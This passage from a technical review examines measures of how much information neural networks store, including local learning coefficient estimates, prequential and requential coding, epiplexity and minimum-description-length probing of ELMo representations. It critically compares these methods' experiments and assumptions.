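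The estimate depends on the sampling settings. With the pull towards w*, a direction of curvature κ (the second derivative of the loss) contributes ½ · nβκ/(nβκ + γ) instead of 1/2. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for language models. At these values, a direction of curvature 10 contributes 1/4 and one of curvature 0.1 contributes only 0.005, so gently curved directions add almost nothing to the estimate. The estimate is also too low if the steps are too small, because the walk doesn't spread out in time. If the steps are too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the walk diverge.

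The best check on the estimates' accuracy comes from deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them. Miki Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficients, which tend to fall as the networks get deeper, even though deeper networks have more parameters. Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of these networks with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely followed the exact values at all sizes. They tuned the settings for each range of sizes, ran walks of 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and discarded the first 90% of each walk.

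Theory does not fully explain this success. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual proofs that such walks converge assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and that linear networks with more than one layer break this assumption. They compared five sampling methods on networks with known coefficients and found that the most faithful was a version of SGLD that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients.

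Few exact values are known yet for nonlinear networks. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends the analysis to three-layer networks with ReLU units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for three-layer networks with analytic activation functions, because an earlier bound was sometimes far from the known values.

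For realistic networks, researchers can only check whether the estimates are plausible. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy, although the training loss usually reached zero whatever the settings.

### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between the LLC and compression on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable.

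They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values between −m and m, choosing m to minimise the loss after rounding. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the damage curves bend sharply there. Other values gave similar patterns. The tolerance is generous, because with the loss in nats, the usual unit, a rise of 0.5 cuts the probability of the correct token by about 39% on a typical prediction.

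Within each model, checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more levels. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98. Setting m to the largest weight instead of optimising it gave worse fits.

Other kinds of compression gave weaker results:

- With SVD truncation, which dropped the smallest singular values in some of the layers, the share of parameters that a model needed to keep mostly rose with the LLC. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model it levelled off late in training, possibly because that model's damage curve bends at a higher loss.
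- With random noise proportional to each weight, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less noise, as expected. With noise of the same size for every weight the pattern was less clear, probably because the weights themselves change in size during training.
- Removing random attention heads and then retraining for 1,000 steps gave curves so irregular that Urdshals and colleagues did not compare them with the LLC.

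Much of the quantization result could come from a shared trend. The estimated LLC rises smoothly with training in all but the smallest models, and so does the number of levels. Plotting the number of levels against the training step instead of the LLC gives similar curves, as Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge. A straight line can easily fit two rising quantities plotted against each other. For example, a line fits the square root of the training step against its logarithm with an R² of 0.97, using values every 10,000 steps from 10,000 to 90,000. Leaving out the first point raises the R² to 0.99.

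A falling learning rate could also raise both quantities, because the sharper curvature that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues linked to rounding damage increases the LLC estimate too. Comparing models trained on the same amount of data at different learning rates would be a much stronger test than following one training run.

The formula for bits per weight implies that the logarithm of the number of levels should rise linearly with the LLC. Urdshals and colleagues describe their compressibility measure as bits in the introduction, but in the results they report a linear fit to the number of levels itself. If they did fit the number of levels, the linear relationship contradicts the formula, although linear and logarithmic fits are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

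A bigger problem is that the formula predicts far too few bits. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula predicts λ/d bits per weight. Since λ is at most d/2, this can't exceed half a bit, but even a two-level grid takes one bit per weight. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds for models of every size, and under the formula, raising the LLC by 100 in the largest model would add only about 0.00000001 bits per weight. The volume law holds only as ε approaches zero, and at this tolerance the constant the formula omits must account for nearly all the bits.

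The estimates probably don't describe the region close to the minimum either. With nβ at 30, an estimate of 100 means that the average loss along the walk was 3.3 above the trained model's, more than six times the tolerance for quantization. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so an estimate can't go much above 300 unless the sampled networks do worse than guessing. This may be why models with millions and billions of parameters get similar values. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values as a problem, along with the unexplained effect of β. The theory supports only β = 1/log n, and their estimates were unstable there. Their walks were only 100 or 200 steps long, but a single estimate for the largest model still took 3.5 hours on one high-end processor.

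For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose's straight-line measurements imply an exponent of about 15 million, while the sampling estimate is in the hundreds. The first is probably too high and the second too low, so the true value could be anywhere in between.

A random walk and rounding both disturb the weights, and in the experiments, checkpoints that are more sensitive to one tend to be more sensitive to the other. The estimated LLC is therefore a reasonable way to rank checkpoints of the same model, but it doesn't measure how many bits a model uses.

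### One attention head at a time

Ranking may be enough to show which parts of a network hold more information. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) let the random walk change the weights of only one attention head. They can also measure the loss on a different kind of text from the training data. The refined LLC estimates how precisely the head's weights must be set for the text used.

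They studied a transformer with about 3 million parameters, two attention layers of eight heads each, and no feed-forward layers. The heads' refined LLCs diverged over 50,000 training steps, and heads with the same function had similarly shaped curves. Heads that attend to the previous token followed a different pattern from induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The largest group was multigram heads, which memorise common phrases and other frequent combinations of tokens.

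In the second layer, the induction heads and a head that matches brackets ended with low values, while heads that had memorised more multigrams ended with higher ones. This fits the idea that a simple rule takes fewer bits to specify than a long list of phrases.

The two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues then ablated each head, replacing its output with its average, to see which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these predictions involved more punctuation and special characters. On code, the second layer's multigram heads had lower values than the induction heads, so the same weights can do less on one kind of text than on another.

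The refined LLC could also fall during training. One head in the first layer first memorised fragments of words such as "transient" and "transactions". Later its refined LLC for simple patterns dropped, and the head began to help a second-layer head match nested brackets. Wang and colleagues confirmed the change by interrupting the connection between the layers. Late in training, interrupting it hurt predictions of nested brackets but had little effect on predictions of simple patterns.

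Three more training runs gave similar curves, although in two of the four runs the network had only one induction head. The evidence comes from one small architecture. Wang and colleagues claim only that the order of the heads is probably right, not that the values are accurate. Their walks were 200 steps long and included the initial steps that Lau and colleagues recommend discarding. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, researchers have since used LLC estimates to study language models with up to 100 million parameters.

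Simpler measures gave some of the same results. The rank of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, counts the curved directions, and half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC. Wang and colleagues couldn't estimate the rank reliably because it depended on the threshold for counting a curvature as nonzero. The Hessian's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, separated some groups of heads but gave noisier curves. They also replaced each head's activations with those from another randomly chosen input and measured how much the loss rose. At the end of training, this ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the refined LLC, usually with less computation.

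## Coding the training run instead of the weights

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, argue that a network's final weights are the wrong thing to compress. Their central case is a model with billions of parameters trained on only a few examples. It can't contain much information, because its starting weights come from a random-number generator with a known seed and everything else comes from those examples. Yet its weights are usually neither sparse nor low-rank, and rounding can shorten them only so far before the outputs change.

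The earlier model with 8 billion weights and ten training sentences is such a case. If each sentence has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, sending all ten without any model takes about 3,100 bits. A receiver who already has the training program and the seed can then repeat the training and get exactly the same weights. Sending the weights themselves at one bit each would take a gigabyte, about 2.6 million times as much as sending the sentences.

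A fairer code for the weights would send only their changes from the starting values. After one step of plain gradient descent on 200 tokens, the change in each matrix has a rank of at most 200. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, describing that change still takes up to 1.6 million numbers. Optimizers such as Adam also scale the step for each weight separately, so the change no longer has a low rank.

### Prequential coding

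A prequential code encodes each data point using a model trained on the earlier ones. The name is short for "predictive sequential", and the approach goes back to a 1984 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid.

In the earlier example, a sender tells a receiver which 2,000 of 10,000 weights changed. Instead of the sender first stating q, the share that changed, both sides can estimate it as they go. After n weights, k of which changed, both estimate the probability that the next one changed as (k + 1)/(n + 2). The first weight takes one bit because the estimate starts at one half. Later weights take about 0.72 bits on average as the estimate settles near one fifth. The total is 7,226 bits, the same as for the best two-part code.

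Blier and Ollivier did this with deep networks and image labels.

1. The sender and the receiver both have the images. They agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. The sender encodes the labels of a small first block, giving every class the same probability.
3. Both sides train the network on all the labels sent so far.
4. The sender encodes the next block using the network's predictions, and the receiver decodes it with an identical copy of the network.
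5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until no labels are left. A last round of training then gives both sides the same final network.

All the bits encode labels that the network did not predict with certainty, and none encode the weights. A network that generalises well from small samples therefore gets a short code.

The next table compares this code with others on 60,000 handwritten digits and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The variational code is the bits-back code of Hinton and van Camp, with an independent normal distribution for each weight. Rows marked "over" include only the bits for the weights, not those for the labels.

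| Code | Digits, bits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits | over 8.6 million | 98.4% | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | over 9,280 | 90% | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

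Training could change the random-subspace networks' weights only along relatively few randomly chosen directions, which a shared seed can describe. For CIFAR-10, the code used 2,900 numbers at 32 bits each. The length of a code for weights therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of weights, but these networks were much less accurate.

Variational training produced codes two to five times as long as the prequential ones, and it favoured small networks that predicted less well. This surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training directly minimises the length of the variational code. They suggest that the optimisation may be imperfect, that independent normal distributions may fit the true posterior badly, or that even the exact Bayesian code may be longer than the prequential one. They doubt that the prior is the cause, since several other priors gave similar results.

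A large network trained on very few images can predict worse than chance, and these early mistakes lengthen a prequential code. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its total code length fell below the uniform code's only after 5,000. Switching between models during the run, for example from one that stopped training early to one that trained for longer, shortens the code.

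### The area under the loss curve

For a language model, the code length of each token is the model's loss on it, in bits, just before the model trains on it. The prequential length is therefore the area under the training loss curve. This pays for the training data as well as for the model, since the receiver ends up with both. To isolate the model's share, Blier and Ollivier propose subtracting the bits that the same data would take if the receiver already had the final model:

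bits in the model ≈ Σ (loss on token i before training on it − final model's loss on token i).

If the model sees each token once and the tokens come in random order, the second loss equals the final loss on average. The estimate is then the area under the loss curve and above the final loss.

Suppose the loss after t tokens is 3 + 7e^(−t/τ) bits per token, with τ equal to 10 million tokens. It starts at 10 bits and levels off at 3. The area between the loss curve and that 3-bit floor is 7τ, or 70 million bits, which is 0.7 bits per parameter for a model with 100 million parameters. Over 2 billion tokens, the complete prequential code would take 6.07 billion bits, nearly twice the size of the raw 32-bit weights. Almost all of those bits come from the 3 bits per token that training does not remove.

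The estimate is sensitive to slow improvement late in training. If the loss in this example fell steadily by another 0.1 bits per token over the 2 billion tokens, that would add 100 million bits, more than the entire early drop. Real loss curves have long tails. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show that if the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as D^(−β), where D is the number of tokens, the estimate grows as D^(1−β) and never levels off. With β at 0.3, ten times as much data gives about five times as many bits.

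Finzi and colleagues also explain why the area is not a valid bound on the model's description length. Subtracting one code length from the other would give the right answer, apart from small terms, if both codes were the shortest possible. Practical codes give only upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds can be smaller than the model's true description length. In the example, the data take 6 billion bits once the receiver has the model. If a better code could use the weights to shorten the data to 5.5 billion bits, the model could need as many as 570 million bits instead of 70 million. Such a code is conceivable because each training token can leave a trace in the exact weights that doesn't show in the model's predictions. Nobody can write the 70 million bits to a file and rebuild the model from it, and even where a short program for the weights exists, the argument puts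 no limit on how long it would take to run.

The estimate can still be useful for comparing models. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used it to predict which clues a network will rely on. Their images of handwritten digits offered three clues to the label: the shape of the digit, its colour, and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. For each of several models that used different clues, they added the model's estimated length to the number of bits it would need to encode N labels. They predicted that a network would behave like the model with the shortest total. As N grew, networks moved from simple clues to more complex ones in the predicted order. If the estimate were wrong by the same factor for every model, the predicted switches would come at different values of N but in the same order.

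### Requential coding

Most of the bits in a prequential code describe details of the training data that hardly affect the model. A different random batch of web text would have trained it about as well, but the code must reproduce the exact batch. Requential coding drops this requirement. It uses the same method as the minimal random code of Havasi and colleagues, except that the shared list of random draws contains batches of training data instead of weights.

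The receiver rebuilds a model called the student. The sender also has a teacher, usually a second copy of the model that trains on real data.

1. The two sides agree on the student's starting weights, its training rule, the batch size, the number of steps and a random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches from its own predictions.
3. The sender picks one of them, using a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
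4. The sender transmits the number of that batch. The receiver generates the batch with an identical copy of the student.
5. Both sides train the student on it and return to step 2 for the next batch.

The receiver never needs the teacher. With KL standing for the divergence KL(teacher ‖ student) over a whole batch, Qiu and colleagues prove that the average message in one step takes at most

KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits.

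Suppose the text consists of independent yes-or-no answers, three quarters of which are yes. The teacher has learned these odds, but the student gives both answers the same probability. A prequential code takes 1,000 bits for a batch of 1,000 answers. The divergence between teacher and student is about 0.189 bits per answer, so the requential code takes 189 bits, plus at most 20 bits of overhead. Once the student has learned the odds too, the prequential code still takes about 811 bits for each further batch, while the requential code takes at most 5.21 bits on average.

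This also explains why the area estimate tends to be too long. Finzi and colleagues point out that it approximates a requential code whose teacher is the finished model from the first step on. The message at every step must cover the whole distance between the student and the final model, although the student can learn only a little from each batch. A teacher that trains alongside the student stays closer to it, so the messages are shorter.

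Qiu and colleagues add two refinements. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps, so that the code doesn't use bits to make the student follow random fluctuations. They also occasionally pause the student, reset the teacher to the student's weights, and train the teacher on real data until its loss returns to its level before the reset. The new teacher performs as well as the old one but is usually closer to the student.

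Sending a real model this way would take far too long, because the sender has to examine about 2 to the power KL candidates at each step. Even the 189-bit message above would require about 10⁵⁷ candidates. To measure the code length, Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. They also prove that a code of this length exists, which is enough for an upper bound on information. For one of their 100-million-parameter models, they estimate with 99% confidence that the actual code length would exceed the reported figure by less than 1%.

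### The 100-million-parameter tests

Qiu and colleagues tried the method on three datasets: web text split into characters, small greyscale images processed one pixel at a time, and web text split into ordinary tokens. The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 2 billion tokens.

Per token, the requential code was one to two orders of magnitude shorter than the prequential code. Its total length stayed below 400 million bits, the size of the weights after 4-bit quantization, in all three cases, by the widest margins on characters and pixels. The prequential codes were longer than the raw 32-bit weights. Even the area estimate was well above the requential length.

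Resetting the teacher uses extra real data. The teachers could train on up to 5 billion real tokens for characters and pixels and up to 20 billion for ordinary text, so part of the saving comes from training the teacher on more data than an ordinary run of the same length would use.

For compute-optimal language models, which train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the rate was near 1 bit per parameter, or one bit for every 20 training tokens. This is well below the maximum of about 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, which suggests that these models use only part of their storage capacity. Except in the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size.

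Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. They took the final loss of the smallest model as the target and measured how many bits each larger model needed to reach it. The models trained on characters and pixels had between 1.7 million and 247 million parameters, and those trained on ordinary text had up to a billion. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of up to eight models with 77 million parameters each also lowered the number of bits needed to match the loss of a single one.

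Larger models have shorter codes here because they learn more from each example, so they reach the target after fewer steps and fewer messages. A code with a fixed number of bits per weight couldn't show this, because its length grows with the model. But the result compares large models that have barely started training with a small one that has finished, so it doesn't mean that a fully trained large model contains less information than a fully trained small one. The receiver also does more computation to rebuild a larger model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the reduction, and that small models might become more compressible if larger models helped to encode their training data.

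Because the requential code is valid, its length can be used in theorems that limit how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. For character models trained on 2 billion tokens, the resulting upper bound on test loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. A bound based on a 4-bit code for the weights got worse for large models, even though their test loss improved. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the requential code kept getting longer, and the bound was best after about one pass.

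### Epiplexity

Epiplexity is a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Finzi and colleagues define it with a two-part code. They consider all programs that can sample data and compute probabilities within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The program's length is the epiplexity, and the average number of bits is the time-bounded entropy. Random strings have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives the best probabilities. Simple repeating strings are low in both. When Finzi and colleagues used the requential code to estimate epiplexity, web text had the most, followed by records of chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random. The area estimate was typically several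 times larger but tended to rank datasets in the same order. Epiplexity describes a dataset at a given computing budget, so estimating it means searching over model sizes and training lengths for the smallest total code length. It equals the description length of a particular network only if that network achieves this minimum.

### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes a different subtraction, intended for fine-tuning. It takes the prequential length of n training labels and subtracts n times the final model's loss on new test data:

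excess description length = Σ (loss on label i before training on it) − n · (final test loss).

The choice between training loss and test loss matters most when a network memorises. Suppose someone gives the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Blier and Ollivier prove that the chance of any code saving more than 11 bits on such labels is below one in a thousand, so the prequential code takes at least about 166,000 bits. Once the network has memorised every label, its training loss is zero, and subtracting that from the code length leaves all 166,000 bits. Its test loss is no better than chance, or 3.32 bits per label, and subtracting that instead leaves about zero. The weights hold 166,000 bits about the training set, but none of them help predict the labels of new images. In practice, a network that has memorised random labels often makes confident wrong predictions on new images,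 which would make the excess description length negative. The paper's proof that the average excess description length can't be negative assumes that training never makes predictions on new data worse.

The paper uses the measure to distinguish eliciting an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. It summarises a companion paper's experiments with small adapters on language models of up to 14 billion parameters. The adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when the model already had the ability, and above 1 bit when the ability was new. Teaching the model a related skill beforehand lowered the threshold by a factor of 10 to 100.

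These thresholds can't be the adapters' storage limits. An adapter that can absorb more than one bit per parameter while learning a new skill has the capacity to absorb as much when eliciting an existing one. Something other than capacity must limit how much it absorbs during elicitation, and the paper leaves the theoretical basis of the thresholds open.

The paper also argues that a single two-way label can carry many bits about which rule governs the data, but this is true only of a surprising label. If one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes" for some input and the others predict "no", seeing "yes" identifies the rule and provides 10 bits. But the learner gave that label a probability of 1/1,024, so encoding it also takes 10 bits. On average, a two-way label can't provide more than one bit.

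### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues tried to put the older subtraction on firmer ground. They call the prequential length minus the final network's total loss on its training labels the prequential regret. Their theorem says that, averaged over datasets and training runs,

regret ≥ information in the weights + KL(true labels ‖ prequential predictions).

The information in the weights is the net bits-back cost of sending them to someone who knows the inputs.

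The theorem assumes that the trained network gives its training labels at least the probability that someone could assign to them after seeing the inputs and the final weights, a condition nobody can check directly for a real network. Replacing the network's probability with this smaller one can only lower the regret, and Bayes' rule then turns the result into the two terms on the right. Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many sets of labels could have led to the same weights. It fails when the network fits badly, or when it memorises so strongly that the weights reveal the labels.

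The theorem also covers less of the used capacity than it appears to. Its prior is the distribution of weights that training would produce on the same inputs if the true source supplied new labels. If every image had only one possible label, the new labels would be identical to the old ones, and the information in the weights would be zero, however much the network had learned. In general, this term can't exceed the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the inputs and the true rule are known. The second term covers the bits needed to learn the rule itself.

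Yang and colleagues then tested whether the regret tracks the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An existing estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. The best competing measure, which also uses internal activations, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72. Across 99 networks on CIFAR-100, the regret's correlation with the gap again exceeded 0.9. Three of those networks fitted their training data so poorly that their regret was negative and couldn't bound any description length.

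Much of the correlation between regret and the generalisation gap is to be expected. The prequential code tests the network on images it has not trained on yet, and networks already trained on at least half of the data encode about half of the labels. The regret is therefore close to a sum of test losses minus a training loss, and the generalisation gap is a test loss minus a training loss. The experiment shows that regret is a practical way to estimate the gap without a separate test set, but it is much weaker evidence that regret measures bits in the weights.

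### Limits of these codes

Singular values and file sizes can be computed from the finished weights alone, but a requential code requires the data, the training recipe and a new run with a teacher and a student. The area estimate is easier to get because it needs only a saved loss curve from a single pass, but it isn't a valid code.

The exact requential code also describes the student, while the network being measured is usually the teacher. Qiu and colleagues reply that this is no different in principle from pruning or quantization, which also accept some change in behaviour to get a shorter code. The reply is convincing for behaviour, because if the student's predictions stay within the loss tolerance of the teacher's, the student's code length is an upper bound on the information needed to reproduce that behaviour. But a similar loss isn't enough to show that the predictions are this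 close, as the changed predictions of the rounded Qwen3-32B showed. The student's weights may also differ from the teacher's everywhere, so the code needn't describe the original weights even approximately.

Two training runs that end with the same network can have different code lengths, for example because one used a higher learning rate. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* argues that this dependence on the training procedure is desirable, since procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. That is a good argument if the aim is to study learning. If the aim is to measure used capacity, a high code length may reflect wasteful training, so only the shortest code found so far is informative.

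A requential code also never gets shorter as training continues. If a model learns French and then trains on English until it forgets all its French, the code still contains the messages that taught it French. The refined local learning coefficient, by contrast, fell when an attention head stopped responding to simple patterns. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that how to remove forgotten information from the code is an open question.

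Finally, these methods give one total for the whole network. Adding a million permanently dead units to the student would not change its predictions, and therefore would not change any message, so idle weights add nothing to the code length. A measure of used capacity should behave this way, but the total doesn't show which weights are idle or even which layers contain them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* lists how information is distributed across a model's components as an open question.

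## Probing representations with description length

A total description length for a whole network doesn't show where the network holds a particular kind of information. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's representation, which is the vector of activations the layer produces for an input. Training changes only the probe, not the network. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using a layer's representations of words, those representations must contain information about parts of speech. Description length is a better score for a probe than accuracy, but it measures the probe's capacity rather than the network's.

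### Why accuracy misleads

A large enough probe can learn meaningless patterns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with what they call a control task, in which they gave every distinct word in an English corpus a random tag. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so a probe could predict the tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

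The representations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word one vector that doesn't depend on the sentence (layer 0) and two that do (layers 1 and 2). On layer 1, a probe with 1,000 hidden units identified the part of speech of 97.3% of words, but it also predicted 92.8% of the random tags. A linear probe, which has no hidden units, did almost as well on parts of speech (97.2%) but predicted only 71.2% of the random tags. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26 for the linear one.

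Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With the linear probe, layer 1 was 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2, but layer 2 was 5.4 points more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did improve it, but researchers have to find such settings by trial and error.

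Probes can also be accurate on networks with random weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. A probe on layer 1 still identified the part of speech of 95.7% of words, compared with 97.8% for the trained network.

### Two codes for the labels

Voita and Titov instead count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. There are n representations x₁, …, xₙ, and each has a label y from K classes. Without a probe, sending the labels takes n log₂ K bits. A good probe reduces this number, but the receiver then needs the probe as well. They tried two ways of including it.

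The variational code charges for the probe's weights θ at the bits-back rate:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average, over θ drawn from β, of Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Here α is the prior over the weights and β is the distribution found by minimising L during training. Voita and Titov used the Bayesian compression method of Louizos and colleagues, which also removes unnecessary units from the probe.

The online code is the prequential code that Blier and Ollivier used for image labels, with the probe as the model. For blocks of labels ending at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the code length is:

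L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θⱼ(labels tⱼ + 1 to tⱼ₊₁ | their representations),

where j runs from 1 to S − 1 and θⱼ are the weights of the probe trained on the first tⱼ labels.

Suppose a sender has 1,000 yes-or-no labels and can use representations from either of two layers, A and B.

| Labels | A, bits per label | A, total | B, bits per label | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
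| 101–200 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–500 | 0.5 | 150 | 0.8 | 240 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.3 | 150 | 0.3 | 150 |
| All | | 480 | | 585 |

Both probes perform equally well by the end of training, so a final test would not distinguish the layers. The code for layer B is 105 bits longer because its probe needed more examples to reach that performance.

Voita and Titov separate the bits needed to describe the probe from those needed to describe the data, using the subtraction that Blier and Ollivier proposed for whole networks. If the final probe's loss is 0.3 bits per label, the data take 300 bits in both cases, and the probe takes 180 bits for A and 285 for B. The theorem by Yang and colleagues gives this split some support when the theorem's assumptions hold.

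### The ELMo experiments

Voita and Titov repeated the test with random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The training set had 950,028 words and 45 possible tags, so the uniform code would take about 5.2 million bits. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Tags | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
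| 0 | Random | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Random | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, yet their code was 1.6 to 1.7 times as long. A vector that identifies the word is enough to predict its random tag, but the probe has to learn the tags one word at a time. On the real task, accuracy is limited because the part of speech of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. But many words follow the same patterns, so the probe learns the real tags quickly.

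The variational probes for random tags are also larger than those for real tags. On layer 1, the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35.

Part of the gap in code length between real and random tags does not depend on ELMo. If 40,000 words each get a random tag with an entropy of 4 bits, the tags contain 160,000 bits that no representation can remove. The experiment is good evidence that code length detects memorisation by the probe, but weaker evidence about what the representations contain.

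Comparing trained and random networks is a better test of the representations, because the labels are the same for both networks. Voita and Titov did this on seven language tasks, such as finding names and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. With layer 1 of the random network, the online codes were 27% to 90% longer than with the trained one, and the variational codes were 8% to 45% longer.

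Voita and Titov also claim that code length is more stable than accuracy. They tried ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags always had the shorter code. Across five random seeds, the ranking of layers 1 and 2 sometimes changed when measured by accuracy but never when measured by code length.

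The claim holds better for the order of the results than for the lengths themselves. For real tags on layer 0, the online code stayed between 163,000 and 173,000 bits across the ten probes, but for random tags it ranged from 275,000 to 438,000 bits.

The two codes mostly agree, although Blier and Ollivier had found variational codes to be much longer than prequential (online) ones. One exception is the task of matching phrases that refer to the same thing. There, the variational code for layer 2 was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56,800 bits against 54,300), while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained network. For names and for relations between words, layer 1 does better under one code and layer 2 under the other.

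### How much data, and which probe

The online code length is the area under the probe's loss curve as the number of labels grows from zero to the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset can change which representation has the shortest code. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found this with ELMo. Layer 0 had the shortest code for parts of speech with 461 labelled words, but with 474,838 its code was 76% longer than layer 1's, which was then the shortest.

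They also give an example where the reversal is easy to calculate. Each input is a string of d bits, and its label says whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. One representation is a single bit that usually equals the label, and the other is the raw string. If d is 100 and the single bit is wrong 10% of the time, it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label, however many labels there are. With the raw strings, a probe that solves linear equations learns the rule after about 100 labels and then makes no mistakes, so the total code length stops growing at 100 bits. The noisy bit gives the shorter code up to about 213 labels, and the raw strings do after that.

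Whitney and colleagues' remedy is to fix a target loss ε and count only the bits above it. If L(i) is the probe's expected loss after training on i examples, the surplus description length is

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, ….

Once the probe's loss has fallen to ε for good, more data add nothing to the surplus. In the worked example, a target of 0.3 bits gives a surplus of 180 bits for A and 285 for B. With a target of 0.2 bits, neither probe reaches the target within 1,000 labels, so the method gives only lower bounds of 280 and 385 bits. It also gave only lower bounds for all three layers on the small ELMo dataset, where comparing ordinary code lengths had led to a premature choice of best layer. On the large dataset, layer 1 reached the target with a surplus 61% smaller than layer 2's, and layer 0 never reached it.

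The ranking now depends on ε instead. In the example with bit strings, the noisy bit ranks well ahead at a target of 0.5 bits but can never reach 0.1. This is still an improvement, because the researcher has to state the target, whereas dataset size is often accidental. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as ε.

A representation's code length also depends on the kind of probe and how it learns, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest combining several learning algorithms, for example by switching between them as Blier and Ollivier did. The ten probes that Voita and Titov tried agreed on how to rank the layers, but all were small networks of the same type, and a very different probe might rank them differently.

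Control tasks don't isolate the probe's contribution either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It predicted 74.5% of random tags correctly, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random tags. Predicting those tags also requires recognising each word, which the representation can make easy or hard. Voita and Titov's figures fit this explanation, because the online code for random tags more than doubled in length from layer 0 to layer 2 with the same probe.

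### Information that was already in the input

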